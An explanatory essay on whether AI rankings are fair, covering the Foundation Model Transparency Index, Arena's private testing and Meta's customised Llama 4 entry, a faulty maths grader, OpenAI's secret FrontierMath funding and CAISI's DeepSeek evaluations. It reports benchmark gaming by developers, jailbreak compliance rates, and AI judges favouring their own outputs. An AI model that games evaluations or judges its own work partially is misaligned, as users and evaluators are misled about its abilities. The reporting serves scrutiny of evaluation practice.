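An AI model can improve on the test alone more easily than a surgeon, who can't rehearse on next year's patients. Its developer can train it on thousands of questions like those in a public benchmark, or tune a version to please the voters in an arena. This raises the model's rank quickly, but its users may notice no difference.

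An outside evaluator gives every model the same tasks, so developers can't avoid hard questions the way a surgeon can turn away frail patients. But they can advertise results from easy benchmarks, where a weak model scores nearly as well as a strong one, or refuse to take part in an evaluation.

### Three editions of the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few AI rankings that have run long enough to show how companies react. It ranks developers of foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) by how much they disclose. Researchers from Stanford and other universities check each company against 100 indicators, such as whether it reveals how much computing power it used for training or has published a policy to protect whistleblowers. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies.

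Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, give the results of all three editions:

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Top score | Companies that wrote their own reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | 0 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 14 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 7 |

The index deserves some credit for the rise in 2024. For the first edition, the researchers looked for information that companies had already made public, but for the second they asked companies to write reports addressing each indicator. In those reports, companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. It's hard to see why they would have published the reports otherwise. This is more direct evidence of cause and effect than any of the hospital studies offers.

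Some of this information was valuable, such as how much computing power companies used to train their models. But Wan and colleagues admit that the earlier editions also gave points for disclosures that weren't useful. A company could get credit for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation". The 2025 edition instead gives credit for disclosing which abilities the company specifically trained the model to have.

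The fall in the average score in 2025 is much harder to interpret. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, altered 36 and kept nine, deliberately making some stricter. They also scored four companies that were not in the previous edition, including DeepSeek and xAI. With these changes, a lower average doesn't show that any company got worse.

Wan and colleagues nevertheless say that earlier progress has deteriorated, and some of the decline seems real. Amazon lost two points, Anthropic five, Google six, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. All of them faced the same new indicators, so a stricter test can't fully explain why Meta lost so much more than Amazon. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs published its computing, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was still among the top three.

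Six companies appeared in all three editions. Among them, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023, but by 2025 Meta was last and OpenAI second-last. Neither seems to have considered its high rank worth much effort to keep. AI21 Labs, by contrast, rose from 25 points to 66.

Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 table. This explanation would fit the evidence from the New York hospitals, which lost patients after being flagged as bad but gained none after being flagged as good. The explanation is still a guess about the companies' motives, since a company can end up in the middle without trying to.

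Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024 the researchers contacted 19 developers and 14 wrote reports, but in 2025 they contacted 23 and only seven did. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it wasn't really an AI developer. A third said this kind of transparency doesn't suit companies that sell to businesses, though the three highest scorers all do. The researchers used public documents to score six of the companies that wrote no report, but Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined and got no score. A company that expects to do badly can sometimes avoid being ranked by declining to take part, much as surgeons can lower their death rates by avoiding risky operations.

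The scores also depend on how much time a company spends on the index. In 2025 the researchers sent every company its initial scores and invited a response. The replies and the corrections that followed raised scores by an average of 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. Inviting responses is good for accuracy and fair to the companies, but a low score can then reflect a lack of interest in the index as well as secrecy.

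Another objection is that the index may not suit open projects. It has indicators for how many people use a model and in which countries, but a group that lets anyone download its model usually can't know either. If the group loses points for lacking this information, it scores lower on transparency because it released its model openly.

The 2025 edition partly meets this objection. Several indicators about use now cover only the channels for which a developer has data. When another company holds the information, such as a cloud provider that knows how much energy the training used, a developer can earn the point by saying so and naming that company. The researchers also exclude non-profit and academic developers because their practices differ from those of companies. Excluding them is fairer than giving them misleadingly low scores, but it leaves out some of the most open projects, which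 might do well in the comparison.

Releasing a model openly doesn't seem to lower a company's score. Developers of open models scored higher on average than the others, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

The index has probably made some companies disclose more, but a company can disclose a great deal about a bad model, so this isn't evidence that a ranking makes AI models better. Showing that ranking models by ability or safety improves them would require separate evidence.

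### Who follows a ranking

People who choose AI models may not pay much attention to rankings either. Seven researchers told Sadeghi and colleagues that they relied mainly on their peers, and one of them estimated that recommendations accounted for 90% of their own use. Sadeghi and colleagues describe all eight interviewees as using leaderboards for rough guidance, but by their own count only three mentioned using them to narrow down a choice.

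Even if the sample were random, seven out of eight would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. But the sample came from one university's network, and five of the eight were PhD students. People who know one another exchange advice about models, so the same few colleagues may have given them the habit of relying on peers.

Interviews are better at showing how a ranking can have an effect. All three specialists in language processing said that reviewers expected them to compare their work with the leading models, and nobody in the other fields reported this pressure. A ranking can thus shape research in one field and be unknown to researchers in another. One of the three had responded by looking for topics that the leaderboards covered poorly, which wouldn't show up in any model's score.

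Peers may also pass rankings on. If one researcher follows Arena and seven colleagues ask her which model to use, the ranking has influenced eight people, but seven will tell an interviewer that they relied on a colleague.

Sales figures would be better evidence than interviews, but a good model will tend to attract customers and rank highly even if no customer ever reads the ranking. To separate the effect of rank from the effect of quality, a researcher needs a case where a model's rank changed and the model did not. Arena created one in October 2026, when its new rule for failed commands changed many models' ranks on the same day. Anyone with daily usage figures for each model could check whether the ones that fell lost users. If customers behave like New York's patients, a drop from third place to fifth will have little effect on usage.

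## Whether models are ranked on equal terms

Arena's new rule for failed commands moved some models down the rankings, but it applied to everyone. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, 13 researchers from the Canadian AI company Cohere and several universities and institutes make a more serious complaint. They argue that in 2024 and early 2025 the site gave a few large companies opportunities that other developers didn't have. Their evidence covers 243 models from 42 developers and includes records of about two million contests between models.

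### Twenty-seven versions of Llama 4

Shortly before a release, a developer usually has several versions of its new model that differ in the last stages of training. Arena lets developers enter these versions under codenames and see the ratings privately. To find out which developers did this, researchers ran a program from January to March 2025 that joined about 150 contests a day and asked the models to identify themselves. Many of the codenamed models' answers included the developer's name. On the main leaderboard, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. The researchers found no private versions from universities.

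The count is rough because models can misidentify their makers, and 14 of the codenamed models never named one. It also probably covers Meta's busiest period, since Meta released Llama 4 that April. But the researchers saw signs that the practice was older. A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and a different Google model took first place a day later. The researchers doubt that a company could return to first place so quickly without testing several versions at once.

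One version of Llama 4, called Maverick, then appeared on the leaderboard under its own name. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer with 27 private versions ended up in second place. But the Maverick on Arena wasn't the one that people could download. Arena soon said, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Arena also released more than 2,000 of the contests and added the downloadable version, which did much worse, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

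In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". In the invented example, suppose Ash's developer got the score of 90 in coding from one version of Ash and the score of 70 for refusing dangerous requests from another. Both scores would be accurate, but no customer could get a model with both.

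LeCun was leaving to start his own company, so he had less reason than most to protect Meta. According to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*, Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle had earlier blamed differences between cloud services when outsiders couldn't reproduce the results. Those differences can't explain the customised model on Arena.

### Keeping the luckiest score

It is easy to condemn a developer for entering one model and releasing another, but harder to judge a developer that enters many versions and honestly releases the one that scored best.

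An arena rating comes from a limited number of votes, so it contains some luck. Suppose a developer enters ten versions that are all equally good. Each has about a 50% chance of scoring above its true level. All ten will score below it only about once in 1,024 tries, so the best score of the ten is almost certain to be too high. In general, if $F(x)$ is the chance that one version scores $x$ or less, and the versions' luck is independent, then

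$$P(\text{best of } N \le x) = F(x)^N.$$

This is smaller than $F(x)$ whenever $F(x)$ is between 0 and 1, so the best score is on average higher than a single score. If the luck follows a bell curve, the best of two equally good versions scores on average about 0.6 standard deviations above their true level, the best of ten about 1.5, and the best of 27 about 2.

The researchers tested this on the real site in March 2025 by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling Arena that they were identical. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, which means a standard deviation of about 10. A developer that entered ten identical copies and kept the best score could therefore expect to gain about 15 points, nearly as much as the 17-point gap between the two copies.

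Arena replied that the two scores had overlapping ranges, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that enters twice and keeps the better score benefits from that noise.

Arena's stronger reply is that the effect is small. In its own simulation, testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes raised the best score by only about 11 points. This fits the same arithmetic, since the best of 50 is about 2.25 standard deviations too high, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports much larger gains from its simulation, though it gives about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. A gain of 100 points from ten versions would require a standard deviation of about 65, far more than voting noise can produce, so the versions would have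 to differ in how much voters actually like them.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, objects to conflating versions that are better with versions that were only lucky. According to the note, helping a developer find a better version is "part of a benchmark's job", and new votes will gradually correct the rating of a lucky one. Suppose a model's first 3,000 votes overrate it by 15 points. If Arena pools old and new votes, the rating will be about 7.5 points too high after another 3,000 votes and about 1.5 points too high after another 27,000.

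Arena is right that the luck fades, but a new model gets the most attention in its first days, and real differences between versions don't fade. The researchers entered two versions of a larger Cohere model that had both been serious candidates for release. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. A developer that can test both on Arena will release the higher-scoring one. Without that test, a developer has to choose on other evidence and may release the lower-scoring one, which will rank behind nine more rivals even though its engineers did equally good work.

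So it matters a great deal whether every developer could test several versions. Arena says they could, since its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and any developer could submit as many versions as Arena had room for. It adds that Cohere itself tested nine in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. But Arena's comparison leaves out Meta and Google. Cohere had never tested privately before this study, and it entered its four versions on the main leaderboard for the experiments.

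In its reply, Arena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test several versions. This suggests that some developers had to discover this on their own under the old policy. Cohere learned of the practice only after complaining in November 2024 that voters rarely saw its model.

Arena had at first answered that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. This answer disappointed Willison, who thought it didn't address the paper's point. A developer can look at the private scores before deciding which model to release, so the rule doesn't prevent it from choosing the one that scored best.

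Cohere had its own reason to be unhappy with Arena. BetaKit's *Cohere Labs head calls “unreliable” AI leaderboard rankings a “crisis” in the field* notes that Cohere's Command A model was in 19th place. The researchers disclosed that some of them had submitted models to Arena. Most of their case doesn't depend on trusting them, because Arena agrees that private testing took place.

### Votes as training material

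Private testing also gives developers data, because a company that runs its own model sees every request that Arena sends it. The researchers estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI's 20.4%. Together, 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

Arena objected that open models had 40.9% of the data, and that a figure of 8.8% left out models such as Llama. The researchers' own figures for the two kinds of open model add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. But that 38.6% was divided among 124 models, while Google and OpenAI together had 39.6%.

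Arena has a reasonable explanation for part of this gap. It shows the best models more often so that visitors enjoy using the site, and large companies tend to have more of the best models. But on some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of the contests, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

To measure how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers against those of a small Llama model on 500 difficult requests from Arena users. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. On MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data improved GPT-4o's ratings of their answers to Arena-style requests without making them more knowledgeable.

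Developers can also benefit because visitors repeat requests. About 7% of the requests that Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

Arena points out that no human voted in the training experiment, which is a good reason not to expect gains of the same size on the real leaderboard. But rankings based on the 500 requests have closely matched those from Arena's voters, so there would probably be some gain. Arena has also defended the use of its data, saying that if it "helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". If the data is that useful, developers that get less of it have a stronger complaint.

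The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included about 88% of the open-weight models and 80% of the proprietary ones. A retired model keeps the rating it earned on older requests, but the mix of requests changes over time. Requests in Russian grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was unusually good at Russian but retired early would have got little credit for it.

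### Arena's rules since the dispute

Arena soon began to revise its rules. In May 2025 LMArena, as the site was then called, said that if more than ten versions of a new model had been in testing at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 fresh votes. In September it extended the idea to any model that had first competed under a codename, and changed the label to "preliminary". It had also begun to give less weight to votes on models that appeared often, so that popular models wouldn't dominate the calculation.

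Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its latest policy, grants some of the researchers' requests and not others:

| What the researchers asked for | Arena's latest policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every private version's score | Arena gives these scores only to the developer |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at once | No fixed limit, only Arena's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
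| Choose contests to reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

The policy also addresses what Meta did. A developer that wants Arena to rank a model before its public release must confirm in writing that the ranked and released versions are identical, and Arena will remove the model if they differ.

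The "preliminary" label is a good remedy for lucky scores, but a developer with 27 versions can still pick the one that voters like best. Singh, Nan and colleagues still made all four of their main criticisms when they presented their work later in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. These were about private testing, unequal access to data, training on that data and retired models.

Outsiders may also find it harder to check whether models are ranked on equal terms. In May 2025 Arena promised to share all the votes behind its public leaderboard from July. By April 2026 it was promising only "a fraction" of its data.

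Arena has continued to adjust its newer rankings, and Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* records two changes in November 2026. Arena tied its scores for AI agents to a fixed group of established models, so that a model's score no longer drops just because the average rises. It also began using AI judges from several laboratories for its Alignment Index, and counts a failure only when most of the judges agree.

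### Tests that suit some models better

An evaluator can treat every developer alike and still give some models an advantage, often because of the scaffold. According to Reiter (2025), OpenAI reported much higher scores for o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, than Alejandro Cuadron got by running the benchmark independently. Reiter says OpenAI's changes to the test were perhaps justifiable but made comparisons with other systems meaningless.

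A shared scaffold can favour some models, but if each developer supplies its own, a ranking compares scaffolds as well as models. Arena now partly addresses this by giving some OpenAI models running in Codex, OpenAI's own coding software, separately labelled entries on its coding leaderboard, so readers can see what Arena tested.

A model can also do badly because of a temporary fault or a poor host. For example, people could have judged the finished version of o1 for months by a ranking based on its faulty early version. A developer can lose places because of another company's hosting, without having done anything wrong. In August 2026, Arena replaced its scores for two Nvidia image systems with scores from Nvidia's own service because the earlier scores had come through another company's service.

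Models are also ranked on different budgets, since many now have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. On October 9, 2026, Arena added Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to its leaderboard for images at "high", xAI's Grok 4.7 at "xhigh" and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol at "max". These labels are accurate, but they don't show what each answer cost, and one company's "high" may allow more work than another's. Requiring the highest setting for everyone would favor developers that can afford to run very expensive models.

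Some advantages are hard to anticipate. In 2026 Arena began interrupting some ordinary chats to ask visitors to compare two models' next replies. It found that a model did better when the visitor had been talking to a model from the same company. Without a correction, companies with popular chatbots would probably have gained the most. Arena added a term to its formula to remove the advantage and explained the change publicly, which seems the right way to handle an unintended bias.

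Requests that nobody makes are much harder to correct for. Arena's visitors lean towards software developers. In a released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A model developer that has worked hard on Swahili or medieval literature can't win votes for that work if no voter tests it, because reweighting can only make existing votes count for more.

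### Marking correct answers wrong

The Open LLM Leaderboard gave every model the same test and marked the answers with the same program, but the program was faulty. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes the faults in how it marked 1,324 difficult mathematics problems. A model had to end its answer with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." If a model wrote "So it's 1/9" instead, the program often found no answer and marked the model wrong. The program also had trouble with intervals and matrices, and it didn't accept 0.333333 as equal to 1/3.

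In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced the program and rescored all 3,751 models that developers and users had submitted since the previous June. On average, a model had solved 61 more problems than its old score showed, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. But scores for Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because DeepSeek's usually put their answers in a box that the old program couldn't read.

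The top four models on the overall leaderboard kept their places, but many others rose by 200 places or more. Mathematics was one of six tests in the average, so a gain of 30 points in mathematics would add five points overall. Thousands of models had similar scores, so five points could move a model up many places.

Hugging Face presented the old program's score as a measure of mathematics, so a buyer who wanted a model for physics homework would have avoided some of the best ones. The program would be a fair test of following instructions, which is a useful skill, because a model that ignores the required sentence has failed to follow them.

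The mistake also shows why equal treatment isn't enough for fairness. The same program scored every model, but it penalised some model families far more than others because of how they wrote correct answers.

### What evaluators owe the developers they misrank

Hugging Face made an honest mistake. Its marking rule came from an earlier research paper, and anyone could use the leaderboard for free. A developer that wants outsiders to test its models has to accept that they will sometimes get things wrong.

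An evaluator's responsibility grows once it has a reason to suspect an error. Hugging Face says users had reported problems, and it first found the faults while looking into Qwen's scores, which were oddly low compared with those Alibaba had published. One user commented under the announcement that they had raised the Qwen problem "a while ago". An evaluator can't investigate every complaint at once, but when a developer's own results are twice as high as the evaluator's, the evaluator should check which are right before leaving the ranking up.

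The evaluator also has a duty to be fair to developers that didn't complain, because wrongly lowering one model's rank raises another's. If Hugging Face had rescored only the Qwen models, it would have moved them above other models whose correct answers it was still marking wrong. It rescored all 3,751 models instead, which was slower but much fairer.

Relying on complaints would also favour some developers. A company whose model ranks too high has no reason to report the error, and a small laboratory may have nobody with time to study the marking. Companies' replies raised their scores in the Transparency Index, which suggests how much a developer can gain from having that time. An evaluator that finds an error in one developer's score should therefore check every other score for the same error, whether it made the score too low or too high.

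Correcting a ranking doesn't bring back the customers or investors that a developer lost in the meantime. But if evaluators had to pay large sums for honest mistakes, universities and small non-profits might stop publishing results, and rich developers could threaten to sue over any bad score. For an honest mistake, a prompt correction as prominent as the original ranking seems enough. A developer has a better claim to compensation if the evaluator knew about the error and left the ranking up, or sold it to buyers as reliable without checking.

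A large company such as Alibaba can publish its own results and expect people to read them. An unknown laboratory might depend on the leaderboard for nearly all its attention, so the same error can do it far more harm. This is a reason to be especially careful with models from small developers, which evaluators also have the least reason to recheck.

### A correct order from an unfair contest

Suppose Birch's developer enters 27 versions in an arena, and the developers of Ash and Cedar enter one each because nobody told them they could enter more. Birch comes first, and a year later a fair contest produces the same order. Ash's developer didn't lose a place it deserved, so it isn't obvious that anybody wronged it.

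If the only purpose of a ranking is to inform readers, then nobody is wronged when models are compared on unequal terms but still ranked in the right order. Readers would have learned nothing more from a fair comparison.

Ash's developer still has some grounds for complaint. If the arena said that it treated everyone alike, it broke its promise, and people can object to a broken promise even when it didn't harm them. Birch's developer also received far more of the visitors' requests, which it can use to train its next model, so the unfair contest may affect next year's ranking even if it didn't change this year's.

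Excusing an unfair contest because its order was right also has a practical problem, since nobody could have known the order was right before the second contest. Ash's developer would have had to trust a ranking from the same people who had given its rival 27 chances. Readers would have had to trust it too, so even those who don't care about the developers have a reason to want them treated fairly.

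This is still a smaller wrong than ranking Ash incorrectly, and it calls for a different remedy. Ash's developer can't reasonably ask for a higher rank, but it can ask for the same access as Birch's developer and for an honest account of how the contest worked.

A fair contest can also produce a wrong order. Arena treated Cohere's two identical copies the same way, but one ranked below four models that the other had beaten. Cohere would have had no grounds to complain about the lower score, as long as Arena printed the margin of error beside it.

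## Whether those who rank can be impartial

Nearly everyone with the money and skill to compare AI models has some stake in the result. Arena earns its revenue from the companies it ranks, and some of the researchers who accused it of unfairness had entered their own models in its rankings.

An evaluator's preferences can bias what readers see even if every published score is correct. In the invented example, someone who wants Ash to win could add a second coding test, someone who prefers Cedar could leave out Birch so that Cedar comes first, and someone who dislikes the whole result could withhold it. To judge how much an evaluator's interests matter, a reader therefore has to ask whether those interests could affect which tests it runs, which models it compares, or which results it releases.

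### A leaderboard with customers

Arena's revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. The money comes from a paid evaluation service that Arena introduced in September 2025. Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. Arena's chief executive describes the revenue as based on consumption and not recurring (Constantin, 2026), so a customer angry about its rank could presumably stop buying quickly.

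When LMArena launched the service, it promised to rank all publicly released models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes unequal treatment that happened before the service existed, so paying customers can't have caused it.

The more likely distortion could occur even if Arena keeps its promise. The service shows developers where their models are strong and weak, based on the reactions of Arena's users, and LMArena says it wants developers to use this to improve their models. A developer that learns what voters dislike can train its next model to avoid it. Arena is like an exam board that also sells tutoring. Even if it marks every paper fairly, the candidates who bought tutoring will probably do better. Arena's flexible pricing for non-profits and developers of open models helps, but a small laboratory still needs engineers who can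 act on the advice.

Arena also shares investors with Anthropic, one of the companies it ranks. In 2025 the venture capital firm Lightspeed led a funding round that valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, lists Lightspeed and another firm, AMP PBC, among the significant investors in a later Anthropic round. Lightspeed also invested in Arena's January round, announced by LMArena (2026). According to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), Lightspeed co-led Arena's next round in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, and AMP PBC also took part.

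Anthropic is worth so much more than Arena that an investor in both could have a conflict of interest. Suppose a firm owned 1% of each company at those prices. If a better rank raised Anthropic's value by 1%, the firm would gain about $6 million. If a scandal over the ranking then cut Arena's value by 10%, the firm would lose about $3 million.

An investor would still need a way to influence the ranking, and tampering with millions of votes unnoticed would be hard. Arena's judgement calls, such as how to score an agent's failed commands, would be easier to influence. Reasonable people could decide them either way, so an outsider would struggle to tell a self-interested decision from an honest one.

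### The sponsor that owned the exam

Funding threatens impartiality more directly when the sponsor can see the questions. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved 25.2% of them, when the previous best was 2.0%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

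*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, an online post criticising the secrecy, points out that the first four versions of the benchmark's paper did not mention OpenAI's support. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* repeats the post's claims that the mathematicians didn't know about OpenAI's role and that most thought only Epoch would use their work.

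Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement but didn't get until shortly before the announcement of o3.

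The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Epoch accepted that it should have done so more systematically, and promised to disclose sponsorship and data access from the outset in future. The benchmark might not have existed without a sponsor from the industry, since Epoch said that a benchmark of this size takes substantial resources and that it had approached several possible funders before OpenAI.

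OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the FrontierMath problems. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for instance by trying several versions of a model on it and releasing the one that does best. Other developers couldn't do this with FrontierMath unless OpenAI let them see the problems. A ranking based on FrontierMath would therefore compare a company that had seen the problems with companies that hadn't.

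The 50 withheld solutions are a weak check on this. If a model solves about 25% of the 50 problems, the margin of error is around 12 percentage points, so an unfair advantage of a few points wouldn't show. OpenAI would also receive the text of those problems and could in principle hire mathematicians to solve them.

Earlier disclosure wouldn't have removed OpenAI's advantage, but readers could have taken it into account when they saw o3's score. The mathematicians could also have decided whether they wanted to write problems for OpenAI.

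### Developers and AI models as judges

A developer that tests a rival's models has a reason to be harsh. Even so, in the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards turned off, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved about as well as its own models or better. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at keeping to their original instructions when a user tried to override them, but weaker against some other attempts to get round their safeguards.

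Neither company presented the exercise as a contest. OpenAI said it wasn't aiming for an exact comparison, because it knew its own models much better and the companies had different kinds of access to each other's. Anthropic also advised caution about comparing the results.

To their credit, each company published findings that flattered the other. But each also knew that the other was about to publish findings about its models. A developer testing a small rival that couldn't reply would have less reason for restraint.

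Rivals can also disagree honestly about what to count. On OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 25 right, and another answers 90 and gets 55 right. The second has more correct answers, but it also has more wrong ones, 35 to 5. Each developer could sincerely prefer the measure that favors its own model.

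Many evaluators now use AI models to mark other models' answers, and these judges can be partial too. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models judging summaries of news articles tended to rate their own above others that human readers considered equally good. Training models to recognise their own writing better increased their preference for it. The models in that study are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

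Even a modest preference can matter in a close ranking. Suppose two models, Birch and Cedar, are equally good, but Birch is the judge and picks its own answer 60% of the time. By Arena's formula, a 60% win rate is a lead of about 70 points. Only 49 points separated first place from twentieth on Arena's text leaderboard in autumn 2026.

Arena now uses a panel of judges from several laboratories for its Alignment Index and takes the majority decision. On a panel of Birch, Cedar and a neutral model, Birch and Cedar might each pick their own answers 60% of the time. When the panel compares Birch with Cedar, these preferences cancel out and each wins half the time. But Ash's developer has no judge on the panel. When the panel compares Birch with Ash, Birch wins 55% of the time if only its own judge is partial and the judges' errors are independent. The panel therefore only halves the bias against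 a developer that has no judge on it.

### "American vs. adversary AI"

Governments don't usually sell AI models, but they may care which country's models rank first. The main example is CAISI in the United States. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of the most advanced Chinese models, so politicians had a say in whose models it would test.

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. The announcement quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it made clear that "American AI dominates".

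MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, quotes the report's disclaimer that including a model did not "assert their superiority over any other model", along with a warning that the measurements had known limitations. CAISI's predecessor had attached similar warnings to its test of o1. The report's caveats are hard to reconcile with what Lutnick said, and his statement probably reached more people.

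CAISI's choice of tests and rival models is also open to criticism. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did, but NIST mentions no equivalent test for false claims that suit the US government. MeriTalk notes that CAISI did not test xAI's Grok, which had been found to produce misinformation and hateful language. Including Grok might have made DeepSeek look less unusual.

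Some of the differences were too large for the selection alone to explain. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

### Eight months or two

CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro put the model about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own choice of tests implied about two months. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* commented that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It also pointed out that CAISI's chart showed the gap between the United States and China growing, whereas Artificial Analysis's index showed it staying about the same.

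Outsiders can't fully check CAISI's result because some of the tests are private. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, which tests whether models can rewrite software in a different programming language, and had not published an in-depth description of it when the report came out. DeepSeek trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 34 percentage points on PortBench, by 39 on a set of hacking challenges that CAISI had compiled, and by 33 on the semi-private version of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. On the other six benchmarks, it never trailed by more than seven points.

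CAISI's tests may happen to suit American models, or DeepSeek's models may do better on public tests because they have had more practice on similar questions. The ARC-AGI-2 result favours the second explanation, since a non-profit wrote those puzzles and the gap is almost the same as on PortBench. Some of the public tests were also too easy to show much difference between strong models.

In its defence, CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop a test on which DeepSeek did well. It could still have chosen tests it expected DeepSeek to do badly on, and the 2025 report had already found the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. The commitment also didn't cover how CAISI presented the results. The chart that contrasts CAISI's findings with DeepSeek's shows only tests where DeepSeek lagged, although the full table appears in the same report.

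CAISI also used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, to rule out errors in the set-up. This is good evidence that CAISI ran the model properly, but weaker evidence that its scaffold suited DeepSeek on PortBench and the hacking challenges, where models work in steps. The public bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified is a better check of the scaffold, because CAISI used the same kind there and DeepSeek came within seven points of GPT-5.5.

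Critics can also object that the cost comparison covered only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than that model, depending on the benchmark. A buyer choosing between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 could not tell from the comparison how much they would save.

The result also depends on the kind of work. DeepSeek charged $1.74 for a million tokens of new input and $3.48 for a million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $0.75 and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. If both models used the same number of tokens, DeepSeek would cost about 70% more for a job with 90% input tokens and about 20% less for one with 90% output tokens.

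CAISI listed among its key findings that DeepSeek was more cost-efficient than other models of similar ability. In 2025 it had reported that a comparable American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best. An agency that only wanted to promote American products would have had little reason to publicise the change.

The two sides also disagree less than the headlines suggest. DeepSeek had a strong incentive to choose flattering tests, but even on those its model only matched American models that were two months old. If each side is biased in the direction one would expect, the true gap is probably between two and eight months.

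### What the government stopped publishing

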